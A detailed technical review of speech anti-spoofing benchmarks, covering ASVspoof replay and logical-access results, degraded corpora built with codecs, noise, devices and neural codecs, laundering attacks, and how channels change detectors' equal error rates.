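In *ASVspoof 2021*, the competition's results paper, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues report that the best entry, T07, had an EER of 24.25%. Its t-DCF was 0.6824, far above the ASV floor of about 0.12. The four baselines had EERs between 38.07% and 48.60%, where 50% is chance. The best of them was again B01, with slightly different settings. Its EER was about three times the 12.73% it had on the hidden recordings of 2019, so its apparent robustness did not extend to a larger set of rooms. Without a detector, the verifier was close to chance against replay, with an EER of 45.44%, compared with 6.48% against ordinary impostors.

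A longer analysis with the same title, *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), breaks the t-DCF down by condition for the ten best entries. Replays were harder to detect when the attacker used a better microphone or loudspeaker, or recorded from close to the talker. The simulation had shown the same pattern of difficulty, though it badly underestimated the error rate. Room size again had no clear effect.

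The 24.25% is harder to interpret because, as the last row of the table shows, a high-quality loudspeaker stood in for the genuine talker in all nine rooms. Both the genuine and the fake speech therefore carried traces of a loudspeaker. In the 2019 simulation only the fakes did, so a detector that had learned to look for those traces could have rejected the genuine speech of 2021. That detector might do better with live talkers than its 2021 score suggests. The 24.25% is correct for its test set but could be too pessimistic as a forecast, the opposite of the problem with the 0.39%. Liu and colleagues list recordings of human talkers among the improvements still to make.

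The 2021 organisers also hid a set of simulated replays among the real ones, made with the 2019 software but with room responses and background noise measured in the same real rooms. Detectors trained on simulated replay did much worse on this set than on the real replays, and four of the ten best entries had a t-DCF above 0.99, which means they were almost useless. The organisers suspect that their simulation lost traces of real playback that help to distinguish replayed from genuine speech, and they caution against using simulated data to estimate performance in real rooms. Simulated test data made detectors look much better than real replay did in 2019 but worse in 2021, so it does not give a reliable upper or lower limit on the error rate.

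### Simulation with noise added

Some researchers still report results on the simulated PA data alone. For instance, Shahriar gives an EER of 5.09% for a very small network on the 2019 PA development partition. Others have tried to improve the simulation.

Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*, added much of what the 2019 version lacked. They included noise at 5 to 40 decibels below the speech, used measured radiation patterns for mouths and loudspeakers, and let the attacker record and replay the speech in different rooms. They also simulated arrays of two to seven microphones, as in smart speakers, because an array can pick up the direction of a sound. They trained detectors only on simulated speech and tested them on ReMASC, a collection of real recordings from about 50 speakers in four settings: outdoors, a quiet room, a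 noisy room and a moving vehicle.

On simulated test data, the EER was between 8.3% and 14.4%, depending on the array and the features. On real recordings, it was often close to 50%. The best result on real recordings was 19.2%, in the noisy room, with a 95% confidence interval extending almost nine percentage points either way. Most results for the outdoor, quiet-room and vehicle recordings were indistinguishable from chance or worse.

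This weakens the idea that missing noise was the main fault of the 2019 simulation, since these detectors had trained with noise. They also did better in the noisy room than in the quiet one in eight of nine comparisons, whereas the 2019 organisers had found simulated and real results closer together in quieter rooms. The talkers kept fixed positions in the noisy room but moved around in the quiet one, which could explain the difference. The experiment was also limited by its training set, which had only 2,960 clips of two seconds each. The simulated rooms were all boxes between three and six metres on a side, with nothing like a car or an open space.

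*Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) also uses microphone arrays but trains its detector on real recordings. The detector has about 6,000 parameters and uses the spread of sound energy over directions, because a mouth and a loudspeaker radiate sound differently. This cue comes from the source itself rather than from echoes or distortion, but a door with a single microphone cannot use it.

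### Replay as a disguise for synthetic speech

The replays in the PA corpus are all of genuine speech. An attacker can also clone a voice, play the clone through a loudspeaker and record it again, so that the room and the devices mask traces of the generator. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. They replayed genuine and synthetic speech in six languages and kept the original labels, so a replayed genuine utterance counts as bona fide, whereas in the PA corpus it would count as spoofed. Their dataset, ReplayDF, thus uses replay as a channel degradation to test detectors of synthetic speech.

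They trained one type of detector, a wav2vec 2.0 network combined with AASIST, on five different corpora. The version trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 14.3% on the original files and 34.7% on the replayed ones. ASVspoof 5 was no better as training material, with 12.5% and 34.8%. The best version, trained on a corpus called ODSS, went from 4.7% to 18.2%. Müller and colleagues then measured its accuracy on each type of speech, in percent:

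| Speech | Original files | Replayed | Replayed, after retraining with room responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6 | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| VITS | 82.2 | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0 | 66.3 | 76.2 |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| Bona fide | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 |

Bark, VITS and XTTS are speech generators. The detector's performance fell because it accepted about half of the replayed fakes as genuine; it rejected almost no more genuine speech than before. Müller and colleagues observed the opposite error in detectors trained on older corpora such as ASVspoof 2019. These detectors had learned to associate poor audio quality with spoofing and tended to flag everything in ReplayDF, including genuine speech. Replay can therefore cause either kind of error, depending on the training data.

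They also ran the kind of test that the 2019 organisers lacked, adding noise to the original files at 15 to 40 decibels below the speech and changing nothing else. Accuracy on the four generators changed by −2.3 to +3.1 points, and accuracy on bona fide speech did not change. For this detector, noise does not explain the damage, and the filtering by loudspeaker, room and microphone is the likelier cause. Noise may still have harmed the 2019 detectors, which had a different task and had trained only on noise-free simulations.

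Retraining with the measured room responses lowered the EER on replayed speech from 18.2% to about 11%. This is a generous estimate of the defence's performance, because the responses came from the same rooms and devices as the test recordings, and a real defender would not know which loudspeaker the attacker owns.

The EchoFake corpus (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) contains genuine speech, replayed genuine speech, synthetic speech and replayed synthetic speech, and only the first counts as bona fide. The paper wrongly describes the 2021 PA data as simulated, but correctly states that neither PA corpus contains replayed synthetic speech. Three detectors trained on the LA half of ASVspoof 2019 had EERs between 43% and 46% on the part of EchoFake with new speakers, generators and devices. One of them, AASIST, had an EER of 0.83% on the LA evaluation partition. Replay is not the only cause of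 the high EERs on EchoFake, since its genuine speech comes from volunteers instead of the VCTK studio and its generators are newer. In addition, a third of the spoofed files are replays of genuine speech, which a detector trained only on synthetic fakes has not learned to reject. Training on EchoFake reduced the EERs to between 12% and 21%.

The best EER on that test is now much lower. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on EchoFake to judge separately whether a human produced the speech and whether a loudspeaker played it. To detect loudspeaker playback, they added constant-Q cepstral coefficients, the type of feature B01 used in 2019, to a large pretrained network. The EER was 3.05% with these features and 8.11% without them. The features may therefore carry information about playback that large speech networks miss.

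Without retraining, the same detector reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of only 38% for replayed genuine speech and 40% for replayed fakes on ReplayDF. He and colleagues also built a Chinese corpus of replayed synthetic speech with 90 pairs of playback and recording devices, and trained on part of it together with a large private collection. The detector identified 97% of replayed fakes from generators it had not met in training, 83% of those from new devices, and 74% when both were new. New devices thus reduced its accuracy more than new generators did. All the test utterances in that experiment were replayed fakes, so the percentages do not show how many genuine callers the detector would reject.

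## How degraded versions of the corpus are made

None of the speech in the logical access (LA) half of ASVspoof 2019 has crossed a phone line. To measure how a phone line affects a detector, researchers degrade the published audio in a controlled way and keep each file's label. They can then score the same sentence before and after degradation. They could collect real calls instead, but Hanilçi, Kinnunen and colleagues (2016) argue in *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* that without the undistorted original, it is hard to separate the effect of the distortion from the effect of the fakes.

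### One utterance through a phone codec

Researchers degrade an utterance from the corpus by halving its sampling rate, encoding it, sometimes discarding part of the encoded data to imitate a bad connection, and decoding what remains. They then convert the result back to 16 kHz, the rate detectors expect, and keep the original label.

| Stage | Samples per second | Kilobits per second | Size of four seconds | Highest frequency |
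|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16,000 | 256 | 128 kB | 8 kHz |
| Resampled | 8,000 | 128 | 64 kB | 4 kHz |
| Encoded with mu-law | 8,000 | 64 | 32 kB | 4 kHz |
| Or encoded with GSM | 8,000 | 13 | 6.5 kB | 4 kHz |
| Decoded and restored | 16,000 | 256 | 128 kB | 4 kHz |

The restored file is as large as the original, but the upper half of its spectrum is empty. Raising the sampling rate only fills in values between existing samples, so it cannot bring back the hiss of an "s" above 4 kHz.

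Mu-law and its close relative A-law are the codecs of ordinary digital telephony. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets out the format in a recommendation known as G.711. ITU's *Pulse Code Modulation (PCM) of Voice Frequencies* (1988) specifies 8,000 samples a second at eight bits each, which gives the 64 kbit/s in the table. The encoder starts from finer samples, with 14 bits for mu-law and 13 for A-law according to Computer Telephony Encyclopedia's *G.711*, and squeezes them into eight. For a sample x between −1 and 1, mu-law approximates the curve

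F(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255·|x|) ÷ ln(256)

The compressed scale preserves detail in quiet sounds but loses a little in loud ones. A sample at 1% of full scale lands at 23% of the compressed scale. Eight bits allow about 128 steps in each direction, so that sample sits about 29 steps from zero, compared with one step on an evenly spaced scale.

GSM Full Rate, an early mobile phone codec, encodes each 20 milliseconds of speech in 260 bits, fewer than two per sample. It stores the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract and a simplified signal to drive it, and the decoder rebuilds the speech from both. Older vocoders in speech generators work on much the same principle. Even a genuine utterance is therefore partly resynthesised after GSM coding.

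Packet loss and discontinuous transmission (DTX) also matter on real networks. Internet calls send speech in packets, often 20 milliseconds long. At 5% packet loss, our utterance loses about ten of its 200 packets, and the decoder has to fill the gaps. With DTX, the sender transmits much less during pauses, and the receiver typically fills them with artificial noise.

Genuine and fake speech need the same treatment, whatever the settings. If only the fakes had gone through GSM, a detector could identify them by their empty upper band alone.

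### Noisy and narrowband copies of the 2015 data

The first degraded copies were of ASVspoof 2015, which also consisted of clean recordings. Hanilçi and colleagues added white noise, babble from many voices, and the sound of a moving car, each at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 0 decibels. At 20 decibels the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at 0 they are equal. The mixing software measured the speech level only while someone was talking, so long pauses did not distort the ratio. The team also marked the pauses on the clean files before adding noise, so that mistakes in finding pauses in noisy speech would not add to the detector's errors.

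They tested each detector after training it on clean speech, and again after training it on speech with the same noise at the same level as the test. Only the first resembles a bank's position, since nobody knows in advance what noise there will be behind a caller. Also in 2016, Tian, Wu and colleagues made a similar set with five noises at three levels, and added room echo (*An Investigation of Spoofing Speech Detection Under Additive Noise and Reverberant Conditions*).

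Telephone versions followed in 2017, when Delgado, Todisco and colleagues built degraded copies in steps for *Impact of bandwidth and channel variation on presentation attack detection*. The narrowband version keeps only the frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz. The landline version adds A-law coding at 64 kbit/s, and the cellular version uses AMR at 7 kbit/s instead. Both telephone versions use the same band-pass filter, so any difference in errors between them comes from the codec. The team also tested only on fakes from generators also represented in the training data, so new attacks did not affect the results. Later designs seldom separate the effects of bandwidth, codec and new attacks this clearly.

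### Two simulated versions of the 2019 corpus

Two groups published artificially degraded copies of the 2019 LA corpus in 2021, both made with open-source software that can add noise, apply codecs, and simulate the responses of rooms and devices.

ASVspoof2019LA-Sim, introduced by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues in *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems* (2021), simulates different recording devices but adds no noise, codecs or room responses. A device impulse response records how a particular phone or microphone makes some frequencies louder and others quieter. The simulator offers 74 of them. Zhang and colleagues picked 12 and applied each to every utterance, which turned 121,461 files into nearly 1.5 million. They focused on devices because they had compared three corpora and found that the average spectrum of the genuine speech had visibly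 different shapes, and a device response changes that shape.

Filtering with an impulse response should do only mild damage. It adds no overtones or hiss, and unlike a phone codec, it does not discard half of the frequency range by design. Detectors still fail badly on the filtered speech, and the cause is the tonal balance of the recordings rather than lost information. Zhang and colleagues kept the original partitions and built an enlarged training set from the clean files plus ten of the twelve copies. The other two device responses appear only in the test.

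ASVspoof 2019 LA-Degraded uses codecs but no devices. Arora, Arora and Rathore (2021), in *Impact of Channel Variation on One-Class Learning for Speech Spoof Detection*, merged the training and development partitions, drew 10,000 utterances at random for development and kept the remaining 40,224 for training. They then applied 16 codec settings in rotation, so the seventeenth utterance gets the same setting as the first and each setting covers 2,514 training utterances. A second version rotates through 45 settings, with about 893 utterances each. They degraded the 2019 evaluation partition by the same rotation method.

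| Type of connection | Codecs | What the settings vary |
|---|---|---|
| Landline | G.711, G.726 | mu-law or A-law; bit rate for G.726 |
| Mobile | AMR narrowband and wideband, GSM | bit rate and DTX for AMR |
| Satellite | G.728, CVSD, Codec2 | packet loss for G.728; bit rate for the others |
| Internet | SILK narrowband and wideband, G.729a, G.722 | bit rate, packet loss and DTX for SILK |

The simulator let Arora and colleagues control each setting, so they could compare the same codec with and without packet loss, which is almost impossible on a live network.

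### Real calls in the 2021 logical access test

The organisers of the 2021 competition sent speech through telephone systems by placing actual calls. They used the 67 speakers and 13 generators of the 2019 evaluation partition, but with new genuine recordings and newly generated fakes. Liu and colleagues list seven conditions in *ASVspoof 2021*.

| Condition | Codec | Sampling rate | Route | Kilobits per second |
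|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | none | 16 kHz | none | uncompressed |
| C2 | A-law | 8 kHz | internet | 64 |
| C3 | unknown, then mu-law | 8 kHz | public telephone network, then internet | unknown, then 64 |
| C4 | G.722 | 16 kHz | internet | 64 |
| C5 | mu-law | 8 kHz | internet | 64 |
| C6 | GSM Full Rate | 8 kHz | internet | 13 |
| C7 | Opus | 16 kHz | internet | 16, variable |

C2 and C4 have the same bit rate, but C4 carries twice the frequency range. C6 and C7 have similar bit rates and also differ in frequency range. Comparing these conditions can therefore help show whether strong compression or the loss of everything above 4 kHz harms a detector more, though each pair also differs in the type of codec.

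For the internet conditions, the organisers used Asterisk, a software telephone exchange, to send each utterance in a separate, automatically placed call. Some calls stayed on a local network, and others went from France to Italy or Singapore. The route made little difference to the detectors, and Liu and colleagues suggest that local calls would be enough in future. C3 is less controlled. Its calls started from a mobile phone in Spain, crossed the public network and ended at a professional internet telephony system. The network may have re-encoded the speech several times, and the organisers could not know how.

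Each condition has the same mix of speakers and attacks, so a gap between two conditions can be attributed to the channel, as Yamagishi and colleagues note in the competition's first results paper. They count 48 speakers because they include only those who play customers, while Liu and colleagues count 67.

File counts also vary between publications. The organisers ranked entries on the evaluation subset, which has 148,176 files. Teams used a smaller "progress" subset of 16,464 files, drawn only from C1 to C4, for feedback during the competition. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) evaluates on the full release of 181,566 files, or 25,938 per condition. The remaining 16,926 files appear to be a hidden subset in which the organisers cut out the pauses with an automatic speech detector, to test whether entries depended on them. An error rate on the full release therefore covers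 both ordinary and shortened utterances, and is not strictly comparable with the competition's results.

The evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021*, provided no degraded training data. Teams trained on the clean 2019 partitions, which they could merge, and could alter the training files with codec software and noise recordings. The plan named A-law and G.722 in advance and said the test would include other codecs. A team could prepare for much of the test by running the training speech through every phone codec it could find, so only some detectors had been trained on the test's codecs.

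### Compressed files in the 2021 deepfake test

The deepfake (DF) task of the 2021 competition imitates audio posted online. The organisers encoded and decoded the speech with ffmpeg and sox, two common audio tools, without sending it over a network.

| Condition | Compression | Kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | none | 256 |
| C2, C3 | mp3 | 80–120; 220–260 |
| C4, C5 | m4a | 20–32; 96–112 |
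| C6, C7 | ogg | 80–96; 256–320 |
| C8 | mp3, then m4a | 80–120, then 96–112 |
| C9 | ogg, then m4a | 80–96, then 96–112 |

These formats save space by dropping the parts of a sound that listeners are least likely to miss. Traces of a generator are often inaudible too, so a codec may discard them. C4 compresses by far the most. C7 uses at least as many bits as the uncompressed speech and should change it little. The two double conditions simulate downloading a clip from one website and uploading it to another.

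The organisers built DF from compressed speech from the 2019 corpus and added speech from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020, in which research teams compete to turn one voice into another. This brought in 26 more speakers, recorded elsewhere, and raised the number of generators to over 100. The evaluation subset contains 14,869 genuine files and 519,059 fakes. A high overall error rate on it could come from the codecs, the new generators or the new recordings. Telling these causes apart requires separate results for each source, which Liu and colleagues provide.

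### Laundering

An attacker may also damage a fake on purpose. In January 2024, about 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. The voice probably came from ElevenLabs, whose synthetic speech is normally clean, but the call was noisy. Ali, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Audio Spoof Detection Robust to Laundering Attacks?*, take this as a hint that somebody had added noise to hide the traces of cloning, a practice they call laundering.

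Their ASVspoof Laundering Database applies each of the following treatments to the whole 2019 LA evaluation partition:

- **Echo:** a simulated room of 10 by 7.5 metres, with reverberation times of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds.
- **Noise:** white noise, babble, the inside of a Volvo, a café and a street, at 0, 10 and 20 decibels.
- **Recompression:** mp3 at six bit rates from 16 to 320 kbit/s.
- **Resampling:** to 8,000, 11,025, 22,050 and 44,100 Hz.
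- **Filtering:** a low-pass filter with its cut-off at 8 kHz.

Five noises at three levels would make 15 noisy copies, but the paper reports 18, and its table of file numbers is consistent with 18. With 18 noisy copies, the database has 32 copies of the partition and 1,388 hours of audio.

The treatments vary widely in severity. Speech sampled at 16 kHz contains nothing above 8 kHz, so the low-pass filter has almost nothing to remove. Resampling to a higher rate discards nothing. The echo is harsh by comparison. By the coordinates in the paper, the talker stands four metres from the microphone, whereas someone on the phone is usually a few centimetres away. Averaging results over all 32 copies would mix near-originals with speech from the far side of a large room, so the average would be a poor measure of performance on either.

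The name "laundering" also doesn't match the design. Ali and colleagues launder the genuine speech as well as the fakes, just as a poor channel would degrade both. A deliberate attacker would launder only the fakes and choose whichever treatment worked best.

*Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) uses the same degradation procedure to create training data, making nine altered copies of each of 18,235 utterances, a tenth of the ASVspoof 5 training files.

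### Neural codecs and the question of the label

ASVspoof 5 included neural codecs in 2024, and researchers have since run the 2019 corpus through them too. Neural codecs compress speech with trained networks instead of hand-designed methods. An encoder network turns the speech into a short series of vectors. A quantiser finds the nearest entry to each vector in a fixed codebook and transmits only that entry's number, and a decoder network generates a waveform from the numbers. A codec that sends 75 numbers a second from a codebook of 4,096 entries needs 12 bits for each number, or 900 bits a second, about a fourteenth of GSM's rate.

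In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) passed every utterance in all three 2019 LA partitions through seven neural codecs, including DAC, Mimi and WavTokenizer, and did the same with two other test sets. The resulting dataset, ANC-Spoof, has about 1.27 million files, including the originals. They count 71,933 original evaluation utterances, more than the official 71,237, perhaps because the corpus folder also holds the enrolment recordings for the speaker verifier.

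Degraded copies usually keep the label of the original recording, but this rule is debatable for neural codecs. Many recent speech generators end with a neural codec's decoder, so traces of the decoder can be evidence of a fake. Because these generators are often proprietary, some researchers imitate their output by running genuine speech through a codec and labelling the result spoofed. Abdullah and colleagues keep the genuine label, arguing that a voice message compressed by an app is still a person talking. The same audio can therefore be bona fide in one collection and spoofed in another, and anyone who pools such collections without checking their labelling rules trains a detector on contradictory labels. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) built an extension of ASVspoof 5 to study how the choice of label affects detection.

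Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, add a useful variation. They process the 2019 evaluation partition with three neural codecs, and with Opus and mp3 for comparison, at several bit rates down to 0.5 kbit/s. Then they compress one class at a time. If B is the bona fide speech, S the spoofed speech and C the codec, they compute

full EER: C(B) against C(S)

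H₁: C(B) against S

H₂: B against C(S)

A high H₁ means that compression makes genuine speech look fake, and a high H₂ means that it hides fakes. Codecs differ in which effect they have, and a single EER on a fully compressed set does not show which it is. H₂ also applies to an attacker who compresses a fake while honest callers send clean speech. H₁ and H₂ come from separate thresholds and do not add up to the EER on the fully compressed set. A low H₂ does not prove that the fake's original traces survived, because the codec may have added traces of its own that push the fake further towards the spoofed side.

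### How the designs compare

| Version | Source speech | What alters it | Training data with the same alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-Sim | all 2019 LA partitions | 12 simulated devices | for ten of the 12 |
| LA-Degraded | all partitions, two of them merged | simulated codecs in rotation | yes |
| 2021 LA | new utterances, 2019 speakers and generators | real calls | none supplied |
| 2021 DF | 2019 evaluation speech and two other sources | media codecs in software | none supplied |
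| Laundering Database | 2019 evaluation partition | noise, echo, mp3, resampling, filtering | none, clean training |
| ANC-Spoof | all 2019 LA partitions, two other test sets | seven neural codecs | for all seven |

The main argument for using real calls is that they contain faults nobody thought to simulate. Simulation lets a researcher change one factor, such as the bit rate, and keep everything else fixed. The two methods differ less in realism than they seem to, because even the 2021 calls carried studio recordings over a real network, not people talking into phones.

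Applying one alteration to each utterance in rotation keeps the corpus at its original size, but each codec is then tested on different sentences, and the groups can get small. Spread over 45 settings, the 7,355 genuine utterances of the 2019 evaluation partition would leave about 163 for each, so a single extra false rejection would move that setting's false rejection rate by 0.6 points. Applying every setting to every utterance takes more storage but tests all settings on the same sentences. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a test set, ADD-C, that passes every utterance through each combination of six speech codecs and five packet-loss rates, giving 12,000 genuine and 12,000 fake files at each loss rate. Part of the speech in ADD-C comes from the ASVspoof LA data.

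A test is easier when its recordings are altered in the same ways as the training data. Training on ten of the LA-Sim devices exposes a detector to most of the test's filters, so only the two held-out devices show how well it handles a new phone. ANC-Spoof provides the same seven codecs for training and testing, so a good result on it does not show that a detector can handle other codecs.

LA-Degraded merges the original training and development partitions, which have no speakers in common. A random split of the merged files puts almost every speaker in both the new training and development sets, so the development set no longer shows how well a detector handles unfamiliar speakers. Merging does not add any overlap in generators, because A01 to A06 made the fakes in both original partitions. The 2019 evaluation speakers also remain separate.

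The speaker leak seems to matter less than the shared simulator. One of Arora and colleagues' detectors had an EER of 0.61% on the degraded development set and 0.88% on the degraded 2019 evaluation set, which has speakers and generators it had not trained on. The 0.88% may be a little low, because the team also used that set for validation. On the 2021 calls, which went over a real network, the EER was 37.56%, more than forty times the rate on either simulated set.

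### What a copy inherits

Apart from the degradation, a degraded version keeps nearly everything about its source. Copies of the 2019 evaluation partition have the same speakers, sentences, recording chamber and generators as the original. The 2021 LA test has new utterances but the same speakers, chamber and generators. The share of fakes also stays near 90%. When a codec is used, its effects are added to those of the studio recording.

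Like the simulated replays, the Laundering Database has less variety than its number of files suggests. Its published count is 235,360 genuine files across 32 copies, but these come from 7,355 readings by 67 speakers.

Adding noise digitally also does not change how the speaker talks, whereas people in a loud street raise their voices. Most recipes apply one kind of damage at a time, but a real call from that street would combine traffic noise, a cheap microphone, a codec and lost packets.

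Codecs also preserve a file's duration to within a few milliseconds, so an utterance that was longer than its fake counterpart in ASVspoof 2019 is still longer after GSM. Liu and colleagues report that the genuine LA recordings have long stretches without speech at the beginning and end, which the text-to-speech fakes lack. Those stretches keep their length, though noise or discontinuous transmission may change how they sound.

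## How codecs and channels change the measured error

A channel can raise a detector's error rate by removing the traces that a generator leaves in fake speech, or by leaving similar traces in genuine speech. On degraded versions of the 2019 logical access (LA) corpus, equal error rates (EERs) range from close to the rate on clean speech to worse than chance.

### What a channel does to a detector's input

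Many detectors use the same kind of input as the baseline B02, which is 60 numbers for each 20-millisecond window. A program measures the energy in evenly spaced frequency bands up to 8 kHz, takes logarithms and condenses them into 20 numbers. The other 40 track how those 20 change from window to window. Half of the bands lie above 4 kHz, and *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* cites an earlier analysis in which high frequencies separated genuine from fake speech best. A narrowband codec removes the sound in those bands from both genuine and fake speech.

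A microphone does something milder. If X(f) is the spectrum of the speech and H(f) the response of the device, the recording has the spectrum H(f)·X(f), and therefore

log|H(f)·X(f)| = log|H(f)| + log|X(f)|

The recording device adds a fixed amount to the log energy of each frequency band, and that amount is the same in every window. Each of the 20 static coefficients therefore shifts by a constant, while the 40 that measure change over time stay almost the same. A person would barely notice the difference, but a detector trained on speech from one chamber has not been trained to ignore it.

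Codecs with low bit rates also leave traces, because they partly resynthesise even genuine speech. Kim and colleagues looked for these traces in AASIST, which condenses each utterance into 160 numbers before scoring it. They drew a line from the average of clean genuine speech to the average of clean fakes and measured where compressed speech fell along it. The neural codec DAC, at 0.5 kbit/s, moved genuine speech close to the fakes, while the fakes stayed about where they were. X-Codec, a neural codec designed to preserve meaning as well as sound, had the opposite effect, leaving genuine speech largely recognisable as genuine but hiding the traces of the fakes.

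### Twelve simulated devices

LA-Sim is the cleanest test of a channel's effect because it changes only the device response. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, LCNN, ResNet and ResNet-OC, on the clean 2019 training partition and tested them on the evaluation partition with each of 12 device responses applied. LCNN and ResNet are convolutional networks, a design from image recognition. ResNet-OC is a ResNet with a one-class training objective, which groups genuine speech tightly and keeps everything else away from that group. The table gives EERs in percent.

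| Network | Clean speech | Average over 12 devices | Standard deviation between devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 3.25 | 27.75 | 7.44 |
| ResNet | 5.23 | 48.78 | 18.80 |
| ResNet-OC | 2.29 | 40.46 | 11.22 |

Both tests use the same speakers, sentences and generators, so the device response must account for the whole increase. The network with the lowest error rate on clean speech was not the best on the filtered speech.

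On one of the devices, ResNet-OC had an EER of 54.98%. At the threshold where its two error rates met, it rejected 55% of genuine speakers and accepted 55% of fakes, which is worse than chance. Fakes tended to score higher than genuine speech, as they did with the speaker verifier on A16. Reversing the detector's decisions would lower the EER to 45.02%, but the operator would have to know which device a caller was using, because the same reversal would raise the EER on clean speech from 2.29% to 97.71%. ResNet's EER must also have exceeded 50% on some devices, because its average of 48.78% could not otherwise have a standard deviation of 18.80.

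Kim and colleagues measured an EER of 63.47% for AASIST on speech that DAC had compressed to 0.5 kbit/s. On the same files, the EER was 45.93% for a smaller version of AASIST and 25.74% for RawNet2, another network that reads the raw waveform. Whether a channel reverses the order of the scores therefore depends on both the detector and the channel.

### Simulated codecs

Arora and colleagues trained ResNet-OC on clean speech and tested it on LA-Degraded, which applies simulated codecs in rotation. They tried three kinds of input: one-second pieces, utterances cut or repeated to the average length in their batch, and utterances repeated to match the longest in the batch.

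| Input | EER on clean speech | EER on degraded speech |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 13.54% | 26.65% |
| Average length | 10.30% | 12.16% |
| Full length | 1.23% | 4.34% |

With full-length input the codecs raised the EER by only 3.11 percentage points, but this is three and a half times the clean rate. With one-second input they roughly doubled an error rate that was already high.

Codecs did much less harm than device responses, which is surprising because narrowband codecs discard half of the frequency range. One possible reason is that a codec treats the frequencies it keeps fairly evenly, whereas a device changes the balance across the whole spectrum. The two teams also prepared their input differently (Zhang and colleagues always used 7.5 seconds of speech), so their experiments are not a controlled comparison between codecs and devices.

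Arora and colleagues used the one-second detectors to study the codec settings. Wideband codecs led to fewer errors than narrowband ones, and high bit rates to fewer than low ones. Errors rose with the share of lost packets. Discontinuous transmission clearly increased errors only at high bit rates. Satellite codecs had exceptionally high EERs, the worst of any group. One of them, CVSD, uses one bit per sample, which the team considers too little for detecting fakes.

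### Bit rate and the order of detectors

Abdullah and colleagues compressed the 2019 evaluation utterances with mp3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random for each file, at four bit rates. They also passed the files through seven neural codecs. They tested published detectors without retraining them. The table gives EERs in percent for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Uncompressed | 96 kbit/s | 48 kbit/s | 24 kbit/s | 12 kbit/s | Average of seven neural codecs |
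|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 2.30 | 13.13 | 7.54 |
| XLS-R-SLS | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 3.59 | 7.33 | 6.21 |
| CLAD | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 2.27 | 4.09 | 6.94 |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | 3.81 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 3.79 | 4.42 | 9.28 |
| XLS-R-2B | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 4.28 | 15.72 | 30.23 |

At 48 kbit/s and above, compression barely raises these detectors' error rates, but AASIST's EER rises almost sixfold as the bitrate drops from 24 to 12 kbit/s. The detectors' ranking also changes. XLS-R-2B is the best of the five on uncompressed speech and the worst at 12 kbit/s. Two detectors trained on altered audio, CLAD and the version of RawNet2 that used RawBoost distortion, are the two weakest on uncompressed speech and the two strongest at 12 kbit/s.

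XLS-R-2B was trained on genuine speech that had been passed through neural codecs and labelled "spoofed". Abdullah and colleagues argue that it learned to treat a codec's traces as evidence of a fake, and so flags genuine speech that an app has compressed. Its average error of 30.23% fits this explanation but does not prove it, since genuine and spoofed speech were both compressed.

The seven neural codecs differ greatly in their effect on AASIST's EER. DAC raised it only to 1.62%, and WavTokenizer raised it to 18.15%. Kim and colleagues also used DAC when they measured 63.47%, but at a far lower bit rate, so the error is hard to predict from a codec's name without its settings.

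### How much of the loss on real calls comes from the codec

*Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Dar and Ross, 2026) reports that the released version of AASIST had an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 evaluation partition and 17.39% on the 2021 calls. RawNet2's EER rose from 4.11% to 12.41%, so the detector that did better on clean speech again did worse on calls.

Codecs cannot explain the whole increase in error on the 2021 data, because the utterances are also new and errors rise even in C1, the condition without a codec. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) reports that AASIST, trained on clean 2019 speech, had an EER of 6.36% on C1 and 11.47% on all conditions together. If its EER on clean 2019 speech was near the published 0.83%, about half of the increase came from the new utterances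 and half from the channel. This division is rough because the 0.83% comes from a different training run.

In a newer experiment, even more of the loss occurs before the codec is applied. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (November 2026) retrained AASIST and obtained an EER of 1.73% on the 2019 evaluation partition, 23.7% on C1, which has no codec, and 30.7% overall. The paper attributes the rise on C1 to unseen generators, but the 2019 evaluation partition has the same 13 generators and the same speakers.

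Part of the rise may come from the makeup of the test set, because this experiment used the full 2021 release, in which about a tenth of each class belongs to the hidden subset without pauses. Even if AASIST had misclassified all of those files, its EER on the other files in C1 would still have been about 15%. Something else about the new utterances, or about this training run, must explain the rest of the rise.

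The measured error depends heavily on the training run. Three experiments with the same design and training data gave EERs of 11.47%, 17.39% and 30.7% on the 2021 calls, although they did not all use the same set of files. The 2026 paper describes an EER of about 30% as typical for AASIST without altered training data, but the study it cites, by Tak and colleagues, reports 11.47%. A single EER for AASIST on 2021 LA is therefore a poor guide to how another trained copy of the detector would perform.

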